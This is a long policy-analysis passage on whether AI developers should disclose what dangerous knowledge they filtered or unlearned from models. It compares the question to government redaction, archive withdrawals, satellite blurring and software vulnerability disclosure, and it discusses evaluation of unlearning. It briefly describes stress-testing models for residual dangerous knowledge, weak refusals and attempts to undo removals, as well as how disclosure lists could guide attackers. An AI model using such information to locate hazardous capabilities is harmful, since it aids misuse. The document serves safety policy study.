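Agencies often release a document with the sensitive passages blacked out. The black bars show where those passages are, and another copy of the document may show the hidden text.

The Second Circuit's New York drone decision, *The New York Times Company v. United States* (2014), first appeared in April with one of the court's conclusions missing from its summary. A version dated 23 June showed that conclusion, the third, which required the government to give the trial judge "other legal opinions" for private inspection. A reader with both versions could see that the April version had concealed the existence of those opinions. This comparison did no harm because the court meant to publish the later version.

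Comparison is more dangerous when two officials redact the same document separately. Suppose each official misses a certain sensitive passage 10% of the time. If both release their copies, the passage will be visible in at least one of them 19% of the time. In nearly all those cases (18 of the 19 percentage points), the other copy will have a black bar in the same place, so a reader who compares the two can see that the passage is worth studying.

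Even a single redacted copy can provide a lead. A Senate report on the CIA's treatment of detainees left some references visible to the agency's "operational control" over prisoners at Guantanamo Bay and to an agreement with the Defense Department. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), those references led James Connell, a lawyer for one of the prisoners, to request the underlying records in 2017. In *Connell v. CIA*, the ACLU of D.C. called the agency's reply a misuse of the Glomar response.

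Courts do not always treat such a clue as an admission. *D.C. appeals court upholds CIA Glomar response*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes the case of a man who wanted to know why the United States had refused to let his grandfather, Sveinn Valfells, into the country. The CIA had officially acknowledged asking the FBI to black out information from the CIA in a report on Valfells. The court still let the CIA refuse to confirm or deny that it had records about him, because nobody could show that the blacked-out passage concerned him. A foreign intelligence service would not have needed that much proof to start investigating.

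### Records that disappeared from the National Archives

Most removal lists would cover knowledge that is already public, and the US government has also tried to withdraw records that were already public. In December 2005 the historian Matthew Aid complained that documents had disappeared from the open shelves of the National Archives, and he later supplied 15 examples. The Archivist of the United States halted further withdrawals while auditors investigated, according to the National Security Archive, a private research group.

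The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found ten efforts that had removed at least 25,315 records. The auditors examined 1,353 of them and judged that 64% contained information that clearly still qualified as secret, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable.

Those percentages describe the sample, not all the withdrawn records, because the auditors sampled small reviews much more heavily than large ones. The Air Force had removed 17,702 records, and only 8% of those sampled were clear mistakes. A review of 134 records had broken the rules in every case. Weighting each sampled review by its size brings the share of clear mistakes down to about 12%, or more than 2,500 records.

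The auditors' more important criticism was that officials often asked whether they could withdraw a record, but not whether doing so would help. Some of the information in the withdrawn records was available in the government's own published histories, or in a CIA database that visitors could search in the Archives' library. The Information Security Oversight Office warned that withdrawing a record could make matters worse "by drawing undue attention" to it. Removing a document from the 1950s may suggest a connection with present security that was not visible before. The auditors did not test this judgement, but it closely matches the worry about removal lists.

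The CIA had anticipated the problem. In one review, it withdrew 3,147 State Department records from 55 boxes, and about half were unclassified records that it removed to obscure which information it was protecting. In the library, doubling the list with harmless titles would barely slow a reader down. Withdrawing the unclassified records hindered honest researchers much more. Some of them filed FOIA requests for those records, and most of the requests had been pending for up to four years. The CIA had also considered withholding all 55 boxes, which would have hidden the sensitive records better but closed the whole collection.

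Archivists put a notice in place of each withdrawn record, which showed everyone where a record had been removed. But the notices gave so little information that researchers could hardly tell whether a record was worth requesting. After the audit, the agencies agreed to announce withdrawals and give the number of records affected. The Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* lists the withdrawals by quarter and responsible agency, and the office was still publishing such reports for the 2009 financial year.

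### Blurred patches on a map

Satellite images provide the clearest example of a removal that revealed what it was meant to hide. The Russian service Yandex Maps had blurred particular sites in Israel and Turkey, almost certainly at those countries' request. Matt Korda, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, searched the whole map for blurred patches and found over 300 sites, including airfields, ports, bunkers and some unremarkable buildings in the middle of cities.

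According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* (2018), each blurred patch gave him the location and exact outline of a site, which he could then look up on Google Earth, where the picture was less sharp but not blurred. The patches also confirmed earlier guesses. He had already identified four Israeli air defence batteries by the interference from their radar, and all four were blurred on Yandex.

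Blurring used to be an effective form of censorship, according to Quartz's *Every significant military facility in Israel and Turkey was just exposed*. It fails when readers can find an unblurred picture of the same place. Without Google Earth, Korda would have known where the sites were but not what they looked like.

He wrote that the blurring revealed every significant military facility in both countries, but his method could not find a facility that neither government had asked Yandex to hide. Foreign intelligence services with their own satellites probably knew about many of the sites already, so the people who gained most were those who had only time and an internet connection.

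The same article describes a safer way to hide things. An American law of 1997 stops US companies from publishing images of Israel that are sharper than those commercially available elsewhere, which in practice has meant a resolution of about two metres. Because the limit applies to the whole country, a fuzzy picture of a street in Jerusalem doesn't indicate that there is anything secret on it, but pictures of harmless places are also less detailed.

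### Lists and totals that reveal little

Governments do publish some lists about secret subjects safely. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons, listed its decisions to declassify nuclear information, going back to 1946, in *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001). The department says the list is meant to show how much information it has declassified and of what types. It warns officials to use other guides when deciding whether to release a document.

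This list points only to things that the government no longer considers secret. Officials still marked the eighth and last edition, from 2002, "Official Use Only" and did not publish it, although the earlier ones had been public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009) recounts that they released its 169 pages only after a FOIA request. The Department of Energy now links to that edition on its website, along with a list of key words for recognising nuclear secrets, which resembles the word lists that AI researchers use for filtering.

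A developer could similarly list subjects that it considered removing but left in the model. This would help users who worry that a filter has removed too much, and it would be unsafe only if the list were nearly complete. Suppose 20 of a library's 10,000 books are banned. If the librarian names 500 permitted books, a reader looking for a banned one still has to open about 452 books on average, down from 476. If she names all 9,980 permitted books, he can identify the 20 banned ones.

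The US Patent Office publishes totals of its secrecy orders instead of a list of the inventions they cover. When a government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and the publication of the application for as long as necessary (Federal Register, 2025). According to figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 financial year. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356.

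Outsiders can use these numbers to check the government's count. The previous year's total was 6,155, and adding the 356 new orders and subtracting the 40 that the government cancelled gives 6,471, which matches the reported total. Outsiders can also see that new orders almost tripled in one year and ask why. They can't see what the inventions were, and the Federation of American Scientists called that secrecy "the whole point" in an earlier report on the figures.

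They also can't tell whether the government was right to suppress any of them. The federation later described the totals as "opaque and unrevealing" and noted that the government had not released its current criteria for imposing the orders (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). Publishing the criteria would show readers more about what the government fears, but it would also give them a standard for judging the orders.

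A count reveals more when it covers a smaller group. The Department of Energy sponsored only one new secrecy order in 2024, so a breakdown by subject would have revealed what that invention was about. An AI developer could safely report how many documents it removed from biology as a whole, as O'Brien and colleagues in effect did for their filter. But if it reported a separate count for each narrow subject, it would also be publishing a list of those subjects.

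### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers already give replies much like those in the table. OpenAI named a category when it wrote that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Google's reference to "other sensitive data" in its account of Gemma 4 is closer to "no number, no list". A complete Glomar response would be hard to maintain for a model that anyone can download. People can question the model about a subject, and researchers can often detect unlearning from its traces, so the developer would soon be defending the kind of fiction that Garland rejected.

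The argument for uniform silence also applies to AI developers. A developer that tells journalists it did not filter geology or economics, but declines to comment on one branch of virology, has in effect revealed that it filtered that branch. It would do better to decide in advance how much detail to give and refuse all questions that go further, including harmless ones.

No one enforces the tests on developers. An agency that wants to withhold its index has to persuade a judge, and the requester can argue against it. A developer usually decides for itself which row of the table to follow, although California's law makes large developers justify what they redact from certain safety documents. The courts' tolerance for secret indexes depends on a judge being able to see them, so it is a poor argument for letting developers keep secret lists.

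The readers to worry about are different too. Easterbrook feared foreign intelligence services because they could learn the most from a list of CIA documents by comparing it with their own large files. A removal list would help the best-informed readers least, since a state weapons laboratory would already know the subjects on it.

The largest difference between an agency's index and a developer's removal list is who holds the knowledge. Someone who learns from an index that the CIA has a certain memorandum still can't read it, because the CIA has the only copies. But if a removal list shows that a developer took a subject out of a model, readers can often look that subject up elsewhere, as Korda could look up each blurred site on Google Earth. A developer's list can therefore be more useful to an attacker than an agency's index, even though the developer is hiding much less. Keeping the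 list private also protects less, since anyone who already knows what to search for can find the same papers without it.

Secrecy orders on private inventors fall between the two cases. The government imposed 25 of them in 2023. An order can stop an inventor from publishing, but someone else can still have the same idea. Publishing an order's subject would tell a rival engineer that the idea was worth pursuing, though he would still have to work out how to do it. Someone reading a list of what was removed from an AI model can often skip that step too, because the papers on the subject are already in print.

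## Software flaws: announcing a weakness before the details

People who find software flaws must decide how much to publish about each one, and when. Most now practise coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix the flaw and later telling the public. Sometimes they also announce early that a flaw exists, without describing it. An AI developer does something similar when it names a subject it has removed from a model but gives no details.

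### Private report, deadline, repair, publication

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team first sends the vendor (the company responsible for the product) a detailed private report and gives it 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes its report 30 days after the fix. If not, it publishes on day 90. A flaw fixed on day 40 therefore becomes public on day 70, and one fixed on day 85 becomes public on day 115.

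The deadline is a compromise between silence and immediate full release. If researchers stay silent, the vendor has little reason to hurry, and users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. Publishing everything at once gives attackers the details before users can install a fix.

Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding a certain flaw on their own. If the vendor takes a year to fix it, attackers have about a 41% chance of finding it first. If the vendor meets a 90-day deadline, the chance falls to about 12%. Publishing the flaw immediately would give it to attackers on the first day.

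A fix also reveals information about the flaw, because anyone who compares the program before and after the repair can see what changed, much as readers could compare two versions of a redacted court opinion. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) argued that AI is well suited to working backwards from a fix, and that similar flaws probably remain elsewhere because programmers reuse so much code. The reader doubted that a 90-day deadline would remain safe for much longer. If AI raised attackers' weekly chance of finding a flaw from 1% to 10%, they would find it within 90 days about three times in four. Bringing the risk back to 12% would require a deadline of about nine days, and few vendors could reliably repair a flaw and get the fix to users that quickly.

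### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

The law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why experts in different fields give opposite advice about secrecy. Computer specialists say there is "no security through obscurity", while the military has traditionally warned that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire argues that each slogan is right under certain conditions. He ranks the relevant factors as high or low without putting numbers on them, according to *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

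How much secrecy helps depends partly on how much an attacker learns from each attack. People under surveillance usually learn very little about it from one conversation to the next, so secrecy helps the eavesdropper a great deal. It helps much less with software, because an attacker can run his own copy of a program thousands of times without anyone noticing and then share what he finds.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, summarise Swire's case for openness about software, which is that flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and that programmers who know about them change the code. Shevlane and Dafoe also cite Shapiro and Siegel, who found that the effect of disclosure depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. Both accounts favour disclosure when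 secrecy would soon fail and defenders can act on what they learn.

Swire announced his paper on the Full Disclosure mailing list, where it met some hostility. The security specialist Dave Aitel rejected its claim that computer and physical security don't necessarily differ. Aitel (2004) asked whether Swire, who would know if someone had stolen his chair, would also know if someone had hacked him that day. He also suggested that Swire consider not publishing the paper. The example identifies a difficulty in testing Swire's model, though it doesn't refute the model. Defenders often can't tell whether an attack has happened, let alone whether a particular publication prompted it.

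In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) objected that the original paper treated disclosure as revealing every detail, which even supporters of disclosure do not recommend. Announcing only that a flaw exists may help defenders prepare without giving attackers much to work with.

### Google's early notices

Project Zero has been testing such announcements since 29 July 2025. It now publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for the team, explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may repair its driver (the software that operates the chip), but phone owners remain exposed until the phone makers include the repair in their own updates. Phone makers who see an early notice know that a repair should be coming and can ask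 about it. Outsiders can also use the notice to measure how long the whole process takes.

The obvious objection is that the notices create an attention hazard by showing attackers which products to examine. Willis expected them to attract more public attention to unfixed flaws, but called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because Project Zero would hold back anything it thought would materially help someone find the flaw. He also admitted that the notices would be unwelcome noise for vendors who supply users directly and have no other companies to warn. But such vendors now account for a minority of the flaws Project Zero reports, and he preferred one simple rule for everyone.

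His best argument is that people already expect any moderately complex system to have flaws. Suppose an attacker is choosing among 100 products. If 95 of them have a serious flaw, a notice about one product raises the attacker's chance of picking a flawed one from 95% to 100%. If only five do, the notice raises it from 5% to 100%. Large software products are probably much closer to the first case, but the attacker also learns from a notice that a competent team recently found something in that product and that users may not yet have a fix.

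By the same reasoning, a developer who says it removed virology from a model reveals about as little as Google does when it names an operating system that has a flaw. Naming an obscure technique may reveal more, because few readers would have suspected that it was dangerous.

The trial has not shown how much the notices help defenders or attackers. Google Project Zero still described them as a trial when it updated *Reporting Transparency*, its running public list, on 3 November 2026. One new entry, for part of Apple's macOS, gave a report date of 30 October and a deadline of 28 January 2027, so attackers could have nearly three months' notice before the details appear. Willis promised to share findings, but Google does not appear to have published any on whether fixes reach users sooner or whether attackers follow the list. It could compare repair times for flaws reported before and after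 June 2025, when the list's coverage began. But AI has changed how people find and fix flaws over the same period, so even a clear improvement might have another cause. Harm would be even harder to measure, for the reason Aitel gave.

Ian McKellar, another commenter on Schneier's post, pointed out that Google gains commercially when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. He added that half the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products and that the team's credibility depended on treating Google like any other vendor. Swire had distinguished security motives from competitive ones in a later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The same distinction applies to AI developers that keep quiet about their filters.

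### A head start for selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June, as the company announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations had a head start of about two months, which is less time than Project Zero gives a vendor to fix a single flaw.

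How much they gained is uncertain. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Organisations outside the programme learnt that hacking was about to become easier, but did not get access to the tool that could have helped them prepare.

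### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic has been more open about some of its discoveries. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, describes two improved attacks on encryption and related methods. The company said that neither affected any system in use. On 30 November it published a further theoretical result, which outside cryptographers judged impractical.

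While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies reported them privately to the US government. The first official public announcement came on 2 December, when ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US agencies responsible for cybersecurity, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems.

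Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Like Google in its notices, the companies acknowledged a problem without describing it, but they set no date for publishing the details.

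They did reassure the public that the weaknesses didn't affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. That helped anyone planning an upgrade, but it also ruled out some places where a curious reader might have looked for the weaknesses.

#### The list of methods to replace

Outsiders already had a much better clue, because on 2 December the NSA had also published guidance for the operators of classified and military networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the guidance told them to find and remove several encryption methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, published an analysis the same day, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). He looked at which methods the NSA told operators to check for, which familiar ones it left out, and where it had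 relaxed its earlier advice. He then named the methods he thought were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed, and inferred the general type of attack the companies had found.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, also read the omissions this way. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), he noted that the NSA still accepted one older method and took this as a sign that AI had made no progress against it, though he allowed that AI might instead have proved the method hard to break.

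Neither company has confirmed these readings. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard a matching account from a source he considered reliable. But the chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume the problem was wider.

The NSA's guidance was literally a removal list, since it told people what to take out of their systems. If Valsorda is right, an outside expert needed less than a day to work out from the guidance roughly where the secret lay. The NSA could hardly have avoided this, because operators can't replace a weak method unless someone tells them which one it is. The NSA could have demanded that they replace every older method equally urgently, but they would then have spent time on sound methods while the weak ones stayed in use.

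Exploiting a weakness also takes much more than knowing where it is. Researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models, and Valsorda suggested that an attack might need resources that few organisations have. The hint would therefore be most useful to a hostile state with strong AI models of its own, and of little use to an ordinary criminal.

#### What a partial announcement costs

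An announcement without details leaves people to guess how worried they should be. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which Bitcoin plunged, cybersecurity shares soared and even experts struggled to judge the danger. An American official felt it necessary to say that nobody needed to hoard food. People were confused partly because Anthropic's harmless theoretical result had appeared two days before the agencies warned about the secret results.

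Soghoian, who works on privacy and security, fears that frightened organisations will replace their encryption too fast, which would cost more than a planned upgrade and could take important systems offline. He also understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so the people best able to reassure others can't explain their reasons.

The announcement coincided with faster repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, adds that the news prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up too. But Anthropic and OpenAI knew the details, so their faster schedule is poor evidence that a warning without details is enough to speed up repairs. Mozilla's decision is better evidence if nobody had briefed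 it privately.

#### Careful disclosure or slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, responded to the agencies' warning in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before the joint statement. She supports withholding discoveries that threaten systems in use while people assess them and prepare repairs, but distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong because researchers spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on this commercial interest.

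Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement when they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But according to two unnamed people cited in the Reuters report, both companies and Google had already paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request. The two people also said that the agency was considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

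The NSA is an awkward choice for that role because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may prefer to use a flaw that the product's vendor would normally want to repair. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. A deadline like Project Zero's would at least limit how long any agency could keep such a discovery to itself.

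### What could count as a repair for removed knowledge

Software researchers can eventually publish the details of a flaw because repairing it makes them much less dangerous. Bakerlee and Alexanian pointed out that biological weaknesses may be very hard to repair. Encryption falls in between, since a new method protects future messages but not those an adversary has already recorded and may decrypt years later.

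| | Software flaw | Weak encryption method | Dangerous biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repair it | The vendor | Everyone who uses the method | No single organisation |
| What the repair is | An update | A different method | Treatments, screening of DNA orders, protective equipment |
| How long it takes | Weeks or months | Months or years | Years, if it is possible at all |
| What stays exposed | Devices that nobody updates | Messages already recorded | Anything the new defences do not cover |

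People have nevertheless used computer security to argue for openness about AI. Shevlane and Dafoe quote Richard Socher, who defended the full and immediate publication of his team's language model by saying that researchers need access to such tools to guard against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that open publication will favour attackers more as models become more capable. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) broadly agrees, but stresses that the balance will depend on the model and on which parts of it the developer releases.

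Whether coordinated disclosure suits removed knowledge depends on what needs repairing. It fits well when an outsider finds that a model still holds knowledge its developer meant to remove, because the fault is in the model. The outsider can tell the developer privately, wait for an improved version and then publish the result. SecureBio followed nearly this course with GPT-6.2 Astra when it reported weak refusals and OpenAI supplied a stronger variant. Testers would need to report faults in open-weight models before release, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

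If the danger lies in the knowledge itself, the repair has to happen outside the model. A developer could keep an entry on its removal list private until companies that make DNA to order can recognise the relevant sequences, or until doctors have a treatment. The researchers who withheld a toxin's sequence in 2013 because no antitoxin seemed to work followed a similar rule. Their case also shows why someone should check regularly whether the repair already exists. Some entries might never meet the condition, and the developer would have to accept keeping those private.

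Project Zero's deadline is harder to copy. It can put pressure on a vendor because Google holds details that the vendor doesn't want published before a fix is ready. A developer that writes its own removal list faces no such pressure, and automatically publishing a biological danger that hasn't been fixed would mainly harm the public. The deadline could instead trigger a review in which someone outside the company decides which entries still need to be secret. Beforehand, the developer could publish a cryptographic commitment (a code that fixes the list's contents without revealing them), so that the reviewer could tell if the developer had later changed the list.

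In the meantime, a developer could publish a notice like Google's early ones, giving the model's name, the broad field of the removed knowledge, the date of the removal and the date of the next review. An attacker couldn't learn from the dates which part of virology to study, but anyone could see if the developer had missed a review date.

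## What is lost when the list of removed knowledge stays secret

A notice that gave only a field and a date would show that a developer had removed something, but outsiders could hardly use it to check the removal or object to it. People who favour publishing the full list can argue that testers could use it to find out whether the removal worked, and scientists could use it to see where the model had become unreliable. Members of the public could challenge a developer that removed too much, and defenders could learn what worries the experts. How much these honest readers lose through secrecy depends on whether they need the list itself or could manage with something less revealing.

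### Checking that the removal worked

O'Brien and colleagues looked at developers who had publicly mentioned filtering and found that none gave precise details of how they had judged its success. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a filter worked or removed some documents but changed very little.

Vague claims are also hard to refute. Suppose a developer says it removed "dangerous virology", and a tester then gets a worrying fact about a virus from the model. The developer can reply that it never meant to remove that fact. If the subject were on a published list, the developer would have to admit that the removal had failed.

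A list would save testers effort for the same reason it would save attackers effort. Suppose a field has 1,000 narrow subjects, and a developer tried to remove 20 of them but failed with four. A tester who has time to examine 50 subjects and picks them at random has only about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four failures. With the list, the tester would find all four by examining the 20 subjects on it.

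When a test's questions are public, outsiders can help fix its flaws. O'Brien and colleagues made two revised versions of WMDP's biology questions because models can sometimes use shortcuts to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without having the knowledge. Such shortcuts can make a successful removal look like a partial failure. If the questions had been private, their owner would have had to notice this problem without outside help.

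A developer could instead give the list to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could check the removal just as well. But the public would have to trust the auditor, and mistakes might last longer, as happened with the toxin whose sequence researchers withheld.

### Damage to nearby knowledge

Removal can take harmless knowledge with it. Li and colleagues tested three models before and after unlearning on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. These are the results for the smallest model, Zephyr-7B, where guessing would score 25%:

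| Test | Before | After | Share of the advantage over guessing that the model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (the target) | 63.7% | 31.2% | 84% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 11% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 4% |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 3% |

The model lost a larger share of its ordinary virology knowledge than of the knowledge Li and colleagues were trying to remove. Virology scores also fell in the larger models, from 57.2% to 22.3% for Yi-34B and from 50.0% to 34.3% for Mixtral. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method "unlearns too much". They had used general encyclopedia text as the retain set because it worked better in practice, but it provided little information about which parts of virology to keep.

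The average over all subjects fell by only one point, so a developer that published nothing else could truthfully say the model had kept nearly all its general knowledge. But a medical student using the model to study virology would get answers no better than guesses, and she couldn't tell this from the published average.

Filtering seems to do less damage. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, though they cautioned that removing so much training data might affect a model in unpredictable ways that standard tests don't measure. Their finding also doesn't cover subjects close to the filtered material, such as virology when the target is dangerous biology, so a filtered model needs the same check on those subjects.

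A developer could give users this warning without a removal list by publishing the model's scores on ordinary subjects before and after the removal, as Li and colleagues did. The subjects would have to be broad. If a developer published scores for 200 branches of biology and only two had fallen to chance, readers would know roughly what it had removed. A score for virology as a whole would reveal much less, and it would still give the student enough reason to consult a textbook.

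### Removals that go too far

Anyone who removes dangerous knowledge from a model has to decide what counts as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is difficult in practice because much knowledge has both good and bad uses, and they avoided the problem by using WMDP to define their target. Li and colleagues had to make the decision themselves, and they published some of their reasons. They included one area of research despite what they described as its significant medical benefits, because they thought public access to information about it would bring little value and could do harm. For chemistry, they wrote questions to measure what models knew but did not try to remove that knowledge, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would be worth the loss of general ability.

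A patients' group might disagree with the first decision, and an arms control expert might disagree with the second. Both can object because Li and colleagues explained what they did. A company that made the same decisions privately would not hear these objections.

Secrecy could also hide removals that have nothing to do with safety. For example, a company might remove evidence that one of its products was harmful and call this part of its safety filter. None of the developers discussed so far is known to have done this. But *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI safety tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives examples of companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

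The records that disappeared from the US National Archives are a closer parallel. A historian noticed they were missing, and auditors then judged that 24% of the records they sampled clearly did not qualify as secret. The historian could complain because researchers had already seen some of the documents. Users of a filtered model usually have no unfiltered version to compare it with, so a mistaken removal would probably go unnoticed for longer.

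A developer could partly answer this objection by publishing its criteria and the fields it applied them to. Critics could then argue that a criterion was too broad, but they still couldn't object to a particular entry without knowing it was on the list.

### What defenders would learn

McCaslin and colleagues argue that publishing test results can help outsiders prepare for dangerous capabilities before they become widespread. Removal lists might also help outsiders prepare, by showing which subjects a well-informed developer considers dangerous.

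Defenders also need to know what their tools lack. Li and colleagues warn that removing knowledge with both good and bad uses, especially in computer security, may harm defenders as much as attackers. Their results support this, since Zephyr-7B lost half its advantage over guessing on ordinary computer security questions. Someone protecting a hospital's network would want to know that before relying on such a model.

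The argument is stronger for computer security than for biology. Almost every organisation has a network to defend, and no developer could brief them all privately. In biology, fewer people can act on a specific warning, and a developer could privately brief many of them, such as the companies that make DNA to order.

### How well developers report their tests

If the list stays private, readers have to rely on the developer's description of its tests. The STREAM standard sets out what such a description should contain for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop the standard's 28 criteria, each worth full, half or no credit. The criteria cover, for example, how many questions a test has, what a typical question looks like and how well people do on the test.

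They also ask developers to state what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, preferably before running the test. In one hypothetical example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. Developers who remove knowledge could also set a threshold in advance, since a developer that sets it after seeing the score can always choose one that the model passes.

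Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, but none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the conditions under which its conclusions would be wrong. The documentation of individual tests met far fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met only 5 of the 19 that applied.

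One of their cases shows how much the details can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its earlier model o1. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later used its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report couldn't see that the newer model had improved.

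A test that is too hard could make a failed removal look successful. If even the original model scores close to chance, the altered model will too, whether or not the removal worked. Readers can spot this only if the developer also publishes the original model's score.

Reporting has improved since then, but unevenly. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in what xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud disclosed about their risk assessments. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Outsiders would need those most to check a claim of removal.

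Fuller reports can also give false confidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat complete documentation as evidence of good testing. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM has the same limit, since a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

### When a developer says its model lacks a capability

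The Frontier Model Forum's brief on reporting biological safety tests notes that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability than when they find that it has one. Outsiders need details of the test to check the claim, and those details are less likely to help anyone misuse the model if the testers have established that the capability is absent. If the model does have the capability, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

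The argument works well for a model that never learnt the knowledge. Suppose a small model scores no better than chance on a difficult laboratory exam. Attackers who read a full description of its failure would mostly learn that they should use a different model.

Removed knowledge is different because it still exists outside the model. If a developer says its model is safe because it removed 20 named subjects, it also identifies 20 subjects that readers can look up in a library. Removing the knowledge from the model doesn't make the list safer, because an attacker can use the list without the model. If the removal also failed, attackers could learn from the list which subjects the model might still contain information about.

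Outside checks are needed more than usual when a developer claims to have removed knowledge from a model. The developer may use that claim to justify releasing an open-weight model, which it can't recall if the claim is wrong. Low test scores are also ambiguous. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers often can't tell whether a model lacked the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. An unlearned model may also still have the knowledge but not show it on that particular test.

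The experts' argument therefore supports disclosing more about the evidence that a removal worked, but not more about what the developer removed. This evidence includes the scores before and after, the kind of test, the threshold for success and how well the removal withstood deliberate attempts to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues published all of these except the threshold in some detail, but withheld the documents their filter had removed.

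Claims of this kind may become more common. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recounts that AI companies used to say their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, although its author thought their reports did not support this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then began saying that their most powerful models might have such capabilities and that they relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. As models become more capable, fewer developers will be able to say that a model never learnt enough to be dangerous, and removing knowledge is one of the few ways left to claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

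### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks if their annual revenue is above $500 million. A developer that relied on removing knowledge to reduce catastrophic risks would presumably have to say so in its framework, without having to list what it removed. Developers must also describe and justify any redactions, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

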